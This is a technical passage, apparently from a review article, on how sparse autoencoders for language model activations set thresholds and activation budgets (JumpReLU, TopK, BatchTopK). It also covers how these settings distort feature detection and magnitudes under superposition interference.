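*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* gives evidence for the first possibility. Most of the very frequent latents in that study came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions and never fired together. Retraining from a different random seed produced different latents but the same subspace. Each pair could represent a quantity that is nearly always present and varies between positive and negative values. If so, a threshold only removes the values near zero, and it makes little sense to ask whether the feature is active.

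### Recipes and released SAEs since 2025

Anthropic published a JumpReLU recipe in January 2025 that uses the tanh penalty described earlier in place of the L0 penalty. It scales activation vectors to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries, and uses a bandwidth of 2 and an initial threshold of about 1.1. For $n = 2{,}560$, the bandwidth is about 40 times larger relative to the activations than in *Jumping Ahead*, and the initial threshold is about 20 times higher on the same relative scale. The recipe also adds a small loss on latents that don't fire, which greatly helped prevent dead latents.

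Anthropic also uses the invented gradients to train all of the SAE's parameters, not only the thresholds. "Jumping Ahead" reports that something similar worked less well than using them only for the thresholds. These results may not conflict, because the two recipes differ in many other ways and Anthropic says it did not test each choice separately. At the initial threshold, with the suggested settings and a decoder direction of length 1, the tanh penalty would lower an isolated magnitude by about 0.02.

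According to the practitioner's post, this version responds to changes in $\lambda$ almost as readily as an L1 SAE and works in toy models. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which adopted Anthropic's setup, found that the SAE's L0 tended to settle near the true number of active features over a range of $\lambda$ values, although less reliably than with L1. This is encouraging, but an SAE with the right number of active latents can still activate the wrong ones or give them the wrong magnitudes.

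Google's later SAEs stayed closer to the original recipe. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) kept the bandwidth and initial threshold at 0.001 and used a quadratic penalty on deviations from a target L0, with targets between 10 and 150. It added a strong penalty on latents that fired often, and reports that no latent then fired on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Thresholds in these SAEs therefore depend on the target L0 and on how often each latent fires, as well as on how much the latent helps reconstruction.

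He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, also used a bandwidth of 0.001 for their SAEs on the Qwen3 models, with target L0s of 80 and 160. Raising the target from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the language model's predictions when it ran on the reconstructions. The additional latents may therefore matter more to the model than their reduction in squared error suggests, and JumpReLU training weighs only that reduction against $\lambda$. However, the SAEs were trained separately, so they differ in more than their thresholds.

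Settings from different recipes can be compared only after adjusting for the scale of the activations. Multiplying all activations by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100, so $\lambda$ must be 100 times larger to keep the same features. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) divides activations by their overall standard deviation, then uses $\lambda = 5$ and an initial threshold of 0.5. For vectors with 4,096 entries, that $\lambda$ corresponds to about 0.001 on the scale of *Jumping Ahead*. Barez and colleagues list $\lambda$, the bandwidth and the initial threshold as settings that need tuning, and consider learned thresholds best suited to projects that have the resources for that tuning.

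Some JumpReLU thresholds are set after training with a different activation function. For SAEs that span several layers, McDougall and colleagues typically train with BatchTopK because it runs more efficiently on their hardware. They then give each latent a fixed threshold, chosen to keep nearly the same latents active. These thresholds result from BatchTopK's limit on the number of active latents rather than from an explicit penalty $\lambda$.

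## TopK and BatchTopK: magnitudes under a fixed activation budget

The TopK encoder computes every pre-activation, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. It has no learned threshold. Training minimises squared error plus a small loss to revive latents that have stopped firing, with no sparsity penalty. The surviving values pass through unchanged, which is why refining them shows no average shrinkage. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU in case one of the $k$ values is negative, but this almost never happens for reasonable $k$.

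### A cut-off that moves with the input

TopK keeps the $k$ largest readings, so its threshold is the $k$-th largest reading and varies from input to input. Suppose that $k = 5$ and that each latent's reading equals its feature's intensity whenever the feature is present. One input contains three features, with intensities 3.0, 2.0 and 1.2, and the largest readings from interference are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. TopK keeps the three real features and the interference readings of 0.4 and 0.3, so two latents fire although their features are absent.

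Another input contains eight features, at 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.7, 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. TopK keeps the first five and sets the last three to zero. It therefore keeps a feature with intensity 1.2 on the first input but not on the second, while also keeping interference of 0.3 on the first. We can infer little about how weak a feature is from a zero in its TopK latent unless we also know the cut-off on that input.

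Gao and colleagues list the fixed count among their method's limitations and would prefer to fix only the average. Some evidence suggests that the right count varies with position in the text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated how many dimensions language model activations occupy at each position, and found that the number rises steadily through the text. They treat this number as an approximation of the number of active features. If the approximation holds, a fixed $k$ is too large near the start of a text or too small later on.

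### Sharing the budget over a batch

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch. For $n$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations wherever they occur. With the two inputs above as a batch of two, it has ten places to fill:

| Input | Readings from real features | TopK output | BatchTopK output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features | 3.0, 2.0, 1.2 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.2 |
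| Eight features | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.7, 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.7, 1.4 | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.7, 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 |

BatchTopK loses only the feature at 0.8 and lets no interference through, but the result for each input depends on the other. If the batch held two copies of the eight-feature input, each would get five places and the feature at 1.2 would be lost again. Bussmann and colleagues train on batches of 4,096 tokens, where these effects of batch composition mostly average out.

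To remove the dependence altogether after training, they replace the batch rule with a single threshold for all latents and inputs:

$$\theta = E_X\big[\min\{\,m_{i}(x) : x \in X,\ m_{i}(x) > 0\,\}\big]$$

They set the threshold by taking the smallest value kept in each batch $X$ and averaging these values over a number of batches. In the example, the smallest kept value is 1.0. If two more batches gave 0.9 and 1.1, the threshold would be 1.0. The SAE then becomes a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every latent. Minder and colleagues instead choose the threshold so that $k$ latents are active on average, which should give nearly the same value when batches are large.

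Bussmann and colleagues show a trained BatchTopK SAE that activates a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Many of the inputs with very few active latents are beginning-of-text tokens, which carry little information. At an L0 of 32, BatchTopK reconstructed activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did, and the language models predicted text better when given its reconstructions. On Gemma, BatchTopK had lower squared error than JumpReLU at every $k$ tested, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at $k = 16$.

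Selecting features by a fixed count or a fixed threshold makes little difference to average error. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 64 and tested each with both rules. Switching from a count to a threshold lowered the variance explained from 85.8 to 85.1 per cent for a TopK SAE and raised it by 0.1 percentage points for a BatchTopK SAE. Strong features dominate these averages, so they are weak evidence about magnitudes near the cut-off.

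### The budget as a penalty

Lubana and colleagues relate both designs to the penalties of earlier SAEs by treating training as Bayesian estimation. Each sparsity rule then corresponds to a prior, an assumption about which latent magnitudes are likely before the input is known. Under an L1 penalty, small magnitudes are more likely than large ones, which pulls estimates towards zero. Under TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, all magnitudes of an active latent within some range are equally likely, so the prior does not pull them towards zero.

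A limit on the number of active latents can be turned into a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier, the price per active latent at which the SAE would choose to stay within the limit. TopK has one limit per input and therefore one price per input. BatchTopK has one limit for the batch and one shared price. For input $n$, the objectives are, up to constants,

$$\|x_n - \hat{x}_n\|^2 + \lambda_n L_0(x_n) \quad \text{(TopK)} \qquad\qquad \|x_n - \hat{x}_n\|^2 + \lambda\, L_0(x_n) \quad \text{(BatchTopK)}$$

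where $L_0(x_n)$ is the number of active latents on that input.

For perpendicular directions, a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent corresponds to a cut-off of $\sqrt{\lambda}$, as with JumpReLU, so squaring the cut-offs in the example gives the penalties they imply. On the three-feature input, TopK's cut-off lies between 0.2 and 0.3, which implies a penalty between 0.04 and 0.09. On the eight-feature input, its cut-off lies between 1.2 and 1.4, which implies a penalty between 1.44 and 1.96. The same latent must therefore remove at least 16 times as much error to stay on in the second input. BatchTopK's cut-off lies between 0.8 and 1.0, so its penalty is between 0.64 and 1.0 for both inputs.

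The equivalence fails when directions overlap, because both designs rank latents by pre-activation and not by how much error each would remove. Suppose each latent's encoder row matches its decoder direction, and the two directions are the earlier ones, with an inner product of 0.6. If feature 1 is present at intensity 2 and feature 2 is absent, latent 2 still has a pre-activation of 1.2. Activating it would remove no further error once latent 1 is on, yet it outranks the latent for a third feature that is present with a pre-activation of 1.0.

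### Features with a small natural scale

A shared threshold can miss features that are always weak. Suppose a feature's intensity ranges from 0.4 to 0.9 and interference never pushes its latent above 0.1. A threshold of 0.2 would separate the two perfectly, but with a global threshold of 1.0 the latent never fires. The same global threshold is too low for a feature that ranges from 5 to 20 with interference up to 2, because its latent will fire whenever interference exceeds 1.0.

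Giving each latent its own threshold helps with this when latents differ in how much they overlap with others. But isolated JumpReLU latents trained with an L0 penalty all end up with the same threshold.

The encoder could lift a weak feature over the threshold with a positive offset, but the offset is also added to the magnitude. An offset of 0.5 turns an intensity of 0.7 into 1.2, which passes the threshold but is 71 per cent too high. *Sparse but Wrong*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, compares the offsets of the two designs on Gemma 2 2B and finds that they vary much more between latents in BatchTopK SAEs. The paper suggests that BatchTopK relies on them because its threshold gets no gradient and can't adapt to the encoder. If so, a single threshold brings back the conflict between detection and magnitude that gated encoders were meant to remove. Gao and colleagues' TopK encoder has no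 offsets for individual latents, so it can't lift weak features this way.

Decoder lengths also affect the ranking. Unless every decoder direction has length 1, doubling a latent's encoder row and halving its decoder direction can get it selected. Designs that write to several places don't fix the lengths, and instead rank latents by pre-activation times decoder length. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which shares one budget among all layers of a model, calls this common practice. It concatenates a latent's decoder directions for the different layers and uses the length of the resulting vector, so the score measures the total size of what the latent would write across layers. The latent's output is still its pre-activation, without the decoder length factor.

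Minder and colleagues instead add the two decoder lengths of a crosscoder latent, which can change how latents rank. For example, one latent might write vectors of length 3 and 4 to the two models, while another writes a vector of length 6 to the first and nothing to the second, both with a pre-activation of 1. Adding the lengths gives 7 for the shared latent and 6 for the other, so the shared latent ranks higher. Joining each latent's two vectors and taking the length of the result gives 5 and 6, so the shared latent ranks lower.

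Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, call BatchTopK's competition an "activation lottery", in which rare, very strong activations crowd out weaker but more informative ones. They instead score each latent over the whole batch and let only the highest-scoring ones compete. On Pythia-160M, a pool of three to five times $k$ latents improved the accuracy of classifiers trained on a few latents but made reconstruction modestly worse. BatchTopK remained best on the combination of reconstruction and automated interpretability.

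It is doubtful that this remedy protects weak features. One of the scores is the square root of a latent's summed squared activations. A latent that activates at 100 on 5 per cent of inputs scores higher than one that activates at 10 on half of them, since their sums of squares per 100 inputs are 50,000 and 5,000, but Oozeer and colleagues say the score favours the second. They planned a direct test on synthetic features of different strengths and frequencies, but training on that data was unstable with their method and they had not completed the comparison.

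The length of the activation vector can distort the competition as well. Pre-activations grow in proportion to that length, but most language models rescale the vector before each layer, so much of the length has no effect on the model's computation. Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue in *Size Doesn't Matter* that BatchTopK therefore gives long vectors too many of the batch's active latents. On the longest quarter of vectors from Qwen3-8B, a standard BatchTopK SAE produced reconstructions 9.5 times as long as the input. This is hard to reconcile with the 77 per cent of variance that the SAE explained overall, so a few extreme tokens or the method of averaging may account for part of the 9.5-fold figure.

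Their alternative multiplies the cosine between the input and the encoder row by the input's length raised to a learned power, which settled near 0.26. The best single latent then classified texts with 81 per cent accuracy on average, up from 67. The gain was smaller but persisted when each token had its own budget, so competition across the batch is not the only cause. But the magnitudes now mean something different, because doubling every intensity on an input raises them by only about 20 per cent, whereas a linear reading would double.

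For the longest quarter of the vectors, the new reconstructions were 0.55 times as long as their inputs. Incomplete reconstruction could account for this without shrinkage, because the reconstructions explained only 25 to 33 per cent of the variance there, and an unbiased reconstruction that explained that much would be about half as long as its input. Gao and colleagues avoid the competition between long and short vectors by rescaling every input to length 1, so their magnitudes measure a feature's share of the vector rather than its absolute strength.

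### Changing k after training

Because $k$ is a setting of the activation function, anyone can change it on a trained SAE. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction keeps improving until $k$ is slightly above its training value, then gets substantially worse as $k$ rises further. The language model's predictions suffered less. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that for an SAE trained on CLIP, a model that links images and text, reconstruction levels off beyond the training value instead of getting worse.

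Raising $k$ after training can increase the error because the magnitudes were fitted to the training budget. Take the vector $(2.6, 0.8)$ from the opening example, with encoder rows again equal to the decoder directions. With $k = 1$, latent 1 outputs 2.6 and the squared error is 0.64, as before. With $k = 2$, latent 2 is also active and outputs 2.2. The reconstruction becomes $(3.92, 1.76)$ and the squared error rises to 2.66. The reconstruction overshoots because each latent's output already includes part of the other feature.

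Training on several budgets at once fixes this. Gao and colleagues add the loss at $4k$, weighted by one eighth, to the loss at $k$. Reconstruction then keeps improving as the budget grows, although it is slightly worse at $k$ itself. When they replaced the count with a fixed threshold in an ordinary TopK SAE, the threshold performed as well as the count below the training L0 but worse above it. After training on two budgets, the two rules were almost equivalent both below and above the training L0.

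Balagansky and colleagues go further and average the loss over every budget from 1 to 128. Their single SAE matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for 32, 64 and 128 active latents. Evaluating the loss at every eighth budget worked just as well. A BatchTopK SAE trained at 128 also kept improving as the budget was raised to 512, probably because its training already mixes inputs with different numbers of active latents. When $k$ was reduced, many latents in the ordinary SAEs were almost never selected any more. This happened to fewer latents in the SAE trained on all budgets.

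A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct well at every budget without recovering the correct intensities. Lowering $k$ removes the weaker latents but doesn't change the values of the others, so each remaining latent has the same magnitude with and without them. In the example, the best value for latent 1 is 2.6 on its own and 2, its true intensity, alongside latent 2. If training weights both cases equally and latent 2 can adjust, the best compromise is about 2.37, which is 18 per cent too high. Training could avoid the compromise only by making the two latents' directions overlap less.

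### When the budget is wrong

*Sparse but Wrong* shows that training with the wrong budget also changes the directions, which stayed correct in the cases above. Its smallest test uses five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each present on 40 per cent of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions exactly.

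BatchTopK permits a fractional L0 because its budget is an average. With an L0 of 1.8, the SAE moved away from the correct solution even though training started there. The latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a component of feature 0, but none of one another. This component was negative when feature 0 instead tended to be absent if the others were present, and there was no mixing when the features were uncorrelated.

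The larger test has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with the correct budget again recovered every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features. At the budget of 5, the trained SAE had a lower squared error (2.73) than an SAE with the true directions (4.88), so researchers who compare designs in the usual way, by plotting reconstruction against sparsity, would reject the correct SAE.

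The paper proves why squared error pushes in this direction. Let features $i$ and $j$ be perpendicular, with intensities $z_i$ and $z_j$, and tilt latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$ by an amount $\varepsilon$. On inputs where both features are present but latent $j$ misses the cut, the error from these two features is

$$\frac{(z_j - \varepsilon z_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}$$

which falls at the rate $2 z_i z_j$ as $\varepsilon$ grows from zero. On all other inputs the tilt costs only an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. With intensities of 2 and 1 and a tilt of 0.1, the error on the first kind of input drops from 1 to 0.63, while an input with only feature $i$ gains an error of 0.04. However rarely latent $j$ misses the cut, a small enough tilt pays.

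This proof predicts a positive tilt for any two features that ever compete in this way. That doesn't quite fit the experiments, where uncorrelated features didn't mix and anti-correlated ones mixed negatively. The proof assumes an SAE without offsets, but a trained SAE can put the missing feature's average contribution into its decoder offset. Other latents then probably absorb only the deviations from that average.

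A mixed direction gives wrong magnitudes even if nothing else goes wrong. Suppose latent 1 has learned feature 1 plus or minus 0.3 of feature 2, rescaled to length 1, and that latent 2 is off. The best-fit magnitude is the projection onto the mixed direction:

| Input | True intensity of feature 1 | Magnitude with +0.3 | Magnitude with −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 2 | 2 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
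| Feature 1 at 2, feature 2 at 3 | 2 | 2.78 | 1.05 |
| Feature 2 at 3 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |

The latent can overestimate the same intensity of 2 by 39 per cent or underestimate it by 47 per cent, depending on a feature it isn't supposed to measure. No scale factor can correct this. Refinement doesn't change the values, because they are already the best fit along the learned direction. That direction would probably still pass a test of directions alone, since its cosine similarity with the true one is 0.96.

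Setting the budget too high seems safer than setting it too low. The SAE still learned the correct features when L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when L0 started at 2 and rose to 11.

### Choosing k

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes estimating it indirectly, by training SAEs at a range of budgets and calculating the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. This similarity should be higher when many latents have absorbed pieces of the same features. In the 50-feature test, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and it was still lowest near the true L0 when 50 features had to share 40 dimensions.

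For BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. In tests on over 100 tasks, classifiers that used a few latents also performed best at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs for these and larger models have an L0 below 100, and the paper concludes that most SAEs in use have too small a budget.

The curves are stronger evidence against very low budgets than for any particular budget. On layer 5 of Gemma, similarity was almost flat over a wide range and reached its minimum at an L0 well above 200, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the bend in the curve instead of the minimum, which had worked on synthetic data. Their supporting proof compares perpendicular features with mixtures of them. If a model's real features resemble one another, the correct directions need not have the lowest similarity. They recommend the measure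 as one signal among several. The measure also requires a separate training run for each budget, and their method for adjusting L0 during training worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

The best budget depends on the measure. Balagansky and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK latents were easier to explain at an L0 of 32 than at 128. In Gao and colleagues' tests, explanations based on token patterns also got worse as $k$ rose, while detection of 61 known properties, using the best latent for each, improved and then declined. None of these tests measures magnitudes directly.

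There may also be no single correct budget. On layer 12 of Gemma, most projections of inputs onto decoder directions were closer to zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, a sign of less mixing, but a separate group was now very large. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that the budget may have been too small for some latents and too large for others. JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own threshold, did much better than BatchTopK on classification at such high budgets.

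An SAE can instead set the number of active latents for each input. Approximate feature activation, a method by Lee and colleagues, assumes that features are nearly perpendicular and adds latents until their combined length is close to the input's. In a comparison in *ClasSAE* (2026), an SAE of this type averaged 1,184 active latents, while the other designs had a target of 380. Overlap between features may be part of the reason. The vector $(2.6, 0.8)$ has a squared length of 7.4, but the squares of its two true intensities add up to only 5, so a rule that assumes perpendicular features would keep adding latents after it had found both.

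## Telling weak features from superposition interference

A pre-activation of 2.5 can come from a feature at intensity 2.5, from a weaker feature plus interference, or from interference alone. The threshold has to separate these cases using only the size of the pre-activation.

As in the toy example for gated encoders, a latent's readings scatter around zero when its feature is absent and around the feature's intensity when it is present. The two distributions overlap for a weak feature, so any threshold lets some interference through, misses some real activity, or does both.

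### How large the interference is

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split a linear reading into three parts:

$$p_i = (e_i \cdot d_i)\, z_i \;+\; \sum_{j \ne i} (e_i \cdot d_j)\, z_j \;+\; e_i \cdot \xi$$

The first term is the signal, the second is the interference, and $\xi$ is any part of the activation vector that no feature accounts for. To keep the calculation simple, we assume that the encoder row equals the feature's own direction and that $\xi$ is zero, so the signal is exactly the intensity $z_i$.

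If the feature directions are random, the interference is the projection of the rest of the activation vector, $v$, onto a random direction. Such a projection is approximately normal, with mean zero and variance $\|v\|^2/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this result to study how encoder rows respond to an average activation vector at the start of training. With $k$ active features of intensity $m$ in nearly perpendicular directions, $\|v\|^2$ is about $km^2$, so the interference has a standard deviation, or spread, of

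$$s \approx m\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

The synthetic benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso uses realistic numbers, with 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active features, whose mean intensities range from 5.0 to 4.0. Taking $m = 4.5$ gives a spread of about 0.95. The benchmark's activation vectors have an average length of 28, which implies a spread of 1.01, close to this approximation.

Arranging the directions more carefully would reduce the spread by at most about 2 per cent. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap between unit-length directions. By this bound, the average squared inner product for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions must be at least 0.00124, compared with 0.00130 for random directions.

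The spread also varies between inputs, because it grows with the length of the vector. Vector lengths in the benchmark have a standard deviation of 5. A vector of length 23 has a spread of 0.83, and one of length 33 has a spread of 1.19, so a fixed threshold is stricter on some inputs than on others.

### False firings and missed features

A threshold of 3.0 is about 3.2 spreads above zero, and a normally distributed reading exceeds that 0.077 per cent of the time, so an SAE with a latent for each of the 16,384 features would have about 12.5 false firings per input. A real feature of intensity $g$ fails to fire when interference pulls its reading below the threshold $\theta$. This happens with probability $\Phi((\theta - g)/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s$ is the spread.

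| Threshold | False firings per input | Missed at intensity 2 | Missed at intensity 3 | Missed at intensity 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 68 | 70% | 30% | 2% |
| 3.0 | 12.5 | 85% | 50% | 6% |
| 3.5 | 1.8 | 94% | 70% | 15% |

If all 34 active features had an intensity of 4.5, two thirds of the active latents would be false positives at a threshold of 2.5. Raising the threshold to 3.5 would cut that share to 6 per cent, but a feature of intensity 2 would almost never register. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same trade-off in trained SAEs, where those with a higher L0 detected more of the planted activity but more of their firings were false.

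False firings also rise steeply on inputs with many active features. With the threshold at 3.0, an activation vector of length 23 would produce about 2 false firings, and one of length 33 would produce about 96. TopK has an advantage here because its cut-off, the $k$-th largest reading, rises when interference is stronger.

The threshold inflates the average magnitude of the weak features that pass it. A feature with an intensity of 2 passes a threshold of 3.0 only when interference adds more than 1, and its recovered magnitude then averages about 3.5, which is 74 per cent too high. The average is 3.8 for an intensity of 3 and 4.6 for an intensity of 4.5. This bias is the opposite of shrinkage, and JumpReLU does not correct it.

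Interference can also lower a feature's measured magnitude or reduce it to zero. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, where features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions. Intensities of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 produce the activation vector (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Feature 2, the strongest, therefore appears weaker than feature 1, and feature 3 appears absent, even though the SAE has no L1 penalty.

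No encoder could recover the original intensities in this case, because 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation vector. The later layers of the network can't distinguish the two either. Cui and colleagues prove that their SAE recovers every feature when features are so sparse that practically no two are active together. Their analysis assumes that the encoder uses the decoder's directions and has no offsets.

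The figures in the table also come from an idealised calculation, and real encoders can do better. An SAE with 4,096 latents, the width Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for their benchmark, would have a quarter as many false firings. The decoder offset can absorb the average contribution of common features, leaving only their variation as interference. Most importantly, the encoder row doesn't have to equal the feature's direction.

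Changing the row helps only if some sources of interference matter more than others. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout has a squared error 21 times lower than the simple projection for these dimensions, when the directions are spread as evenly as possible and all features vary equally. But that readout is the simple projection multiplied by 0.047, so it shrinks signal and interference equally and detects features no better.

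When some features are much more common than others, the encoder can avoid the directions of the common ones. In 768 dimensions, making an encoder row perpendicular to the directions of the 100 most common features removes their interference. Restoring the signal to full strength then increases the interference from the remaining features by about 7 per cent. This increase can be worth accepting in the benchmark, where the most common features fire on up to 40 per cent of samples.

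Linear classifiers trained on the true labels detect features more accurately than SAEs do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one for each of the 4,096 most common features. Each classifier applies a threshold to a linear reading, as a JumpReLU latent does. The classifiers' average F1 score (which combines missed and false detections, with 1 as a perfect score) was 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Some of this difference comes from the SAE's imperfect directions, so it doesn't measure how much better thresholds alone would improve detection.

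### The threshold with the fewest errors

Suppose that a feature is present on a fraction $\pi$ of inputs, always with intensity $g$. The threshold that minimises the total number of errors is the reading at which presence and absence are equally likely:

$$\theta^* = \frac{g}{2} + \frac{s^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{1 - \pi}{\pi}$$

The first term is the midpoint between the centres of the two distributions. The second raises the threshold for rare features, which are absent on many more inputs and so have more chances to fire falsely.

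For an intensity of 4.5 and a spread of 0.95, the best threshold rises as features become rarer. It is 2.33 for a feature present on 40 per cent of inputs, 3.48 at 0.2 per cent (the average frequency in the benchmark) and 3.76 at 0.05 per cent. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014), which analyses recordings from nerve cells in the brain's medial temporal lobe, similarly states that a cell's strong responses are reliable only if its false-positive rate is well below the fraction of stimuli it is meant to respond to.

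When a feature is weak and rare, the threshold that minimizes total errors misses nearly all of its occurrences. At an intensity of 2 and a frequency of 0.2 per cent, that threshold is 3.77 and misses 97 per cent of them. A lower threshold would add more false firings than it recovered real ones. Someone searching for a rare but dangerous property might still prefer the lower threshold, because the formula weights both kinds of error equally.

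### Where training puts the threshold

JumpReLU training has no labels for presence and absence. As explained earlier, its threshold rests where the average saving in squared error from turning the latent on equals the penalty $\lambda$. Let $r$ be the residual along the latent's decoder direction when the latent is off, meaning the part of the input along that direction that the other latents haven't reconstructed. The condition from *Jumping Ahead* is then

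$$2\theta\, E[r \mid p = \theta] - \theta^2 = \lambda$$

For an isolated feature, $r$ equals $\theta$ and the threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$, as in the earlier section on JumpReLU. The same is true of interference that no other latent explains, so with $\lambda = 6.25$ the threshold is 2.5 and any interference above 2.5 passes through.

The result is very different if the other latents reconstruct their own features exactly. The residual is then $g$ when the feature is present and zero when it is absent, and its average at the threshold is $g$ times the probability that the feature is present. For an intensity of 4.5 and $\lambda = 6.25$, the condition gives these thresholds:

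| Frequency of the feature | Fewest errors | Training, interference explained | Training, interference unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.33 | 2.38 | 2.50 |
| 0.2% | 3.48 | 3.55 | 2.50 |
| 0.05% | 3.76 | 3.85 | 2.50 |

Frequency appears explicitly in the error-minimising formula but not in the training condition, where it affects the threshold only by changing the typical residual at that reading. If other latents explain the interference, a rare feature has more inputs at the threshold with no residual, and the threshold rises to nearly the error-minimising value. The penalty then has little effect. For the feature with a frequency of 0.2 per cent, raising $\lambda$ from almost 0 to 9 would move the threshold only from 3.38 to 3.63.

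If nothing else accounts for the interference, a given reading leaves the same residual whatever its source, so the threshold does not depend on how often the feature occurs. The shared threshold of 2.5 suits the common feature, with fewer than 1 per cent of its firings false, but about 90 per cent of firings are false for the rarest feature in the table.

Trained SAEs probably fall between these two cases. An SAE with fewer latents than the model has features can't explain the interference from the features it lacks. If the other latents leave on average a fraction $a$ of each reading unexplained, the resting point is

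$$\theta = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2a - 1}}$$

At $a = 0.6$, the threshold is 2.2 times that for an isolated feature. At $a = 0.5$ or below, activating the latent never reduces the error on average, so the threshold keeps rising.

Training can also reject features that are really present. One case is the earlier example of raising $k$ on the vector $(2.6, 0.8)$, now with $\lambda = 0.4$. Latent 1 already accounts for all but 0.64 of latent 2's reading of 2.2, so turning latent 2 on increases the squared error by 2.02.

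An input with only feature 2, at intensity 2.2, gives latent 2 the same reading, but activating the latent on this input reduces the error by 4.84. The threshold depends on the average reduction over both kinds of input. If more than 65 per cent of the inputs that give a reading of 2.2 are of the first kind, the average reduction is less than $\lambda$ and the threshold rises above 2.2. Latent 2 then stays off on all of these inputs, although feature 2 is present in every one. A better encoder row would solve the problem in this example, but not when there are more features than dimensions.

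Interference also makes an SAE more vulnerable to an L0 that is set too low. *Sparse but Wrong* repeated its test with five features after giving their directions small overlaps. The true L0 was 2. The earlier setting of 1.8 now disrupted the SAE too much for a useful comparison, so the test used 1.9. The latents still mixed correlated features, and the results were somewhat noisier.

### Adding noise to the pre-activations

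Baker and Li's noise experiments tested how stable learned thresholds are. Their SAEs had 2,048 latents and a target L0 of 256, and took 512-dimensional activation vectors from GELU-1L as input. The encoder drew new noise on every pass, and training adjusted the amount of noise from a chosen starting value.

| Starting noise (standard deviation) | L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 92% |
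| 0.05 | 270 | 78% |
| 0.14 | 268 | 71% |
| 0.22 | 331 | 63% |
| 0.37 | 203 | 47% |
| 0.61 | 122 | 34% |

At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 203 and 122. Baker and Li explain that the noise pushed readings below the threshold faster than the sparsity loss could lower the threshold to compensate. This doesn't explain the rise to 331 at intermediate noise. L0 may have risen there because far more latents are off than on, so moderate noise could push more readings over the threshold than under it.

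Noise damaged the reconstruction even where L0 stayed near its target. As the starting noise value fell from 0.17 to 0.05, the variance explained rose from 68 to 78 per cent. Throughout that range, about 71 per cent of the latents active in either of two passes over the same token were active in both, so the improvement didn't come from a more stable set of active latents. It may have come from the magnitudes, since each one includes the noise added to its reading.

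TopK kept its L0 fixed, but the set of latents it selected was much less stable. Even at the lowest noise level, two passes shared only 29 per cent of their selected latents. In a TopK SAE trained without noise, the median gap between the smallest reading kept and the largest one discarded was 0.0001. Neighbouring values will always be close among thousands of readings, but a gap this small is no evidence of a natural boundary between features and interference.

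These experiments are better evidence of how sensitive thresholds are than of how much interference reaches them. An encoder can cancel part of the interference because the input determines it, but it can't learn to predict random noise, which changes on every pass. The target of 256 active latents for 512 dimensions is also unusually high, and Baker and Li tested only one layer of one small model.

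### One linear pass against iterative inference

An iterative solver can reduce interference by fitting and subtracting the strong features first. In the worked example, 34 features of intensity 4.5 produce interference with a spread of 0.95. If the solver identifies 30 of them and subtracts their contributions exactly, the other four produce a spread of 0.32. A threshold of 1.03 then allows no more false firings than a threshold of 3.0 did before. Even if each subtracted magnitude were wrong by about 0.95, the spread would be only 0.37. An ordinary SAE encoder computes every latent from the original vector, so it has to detect weak features against the full interference.

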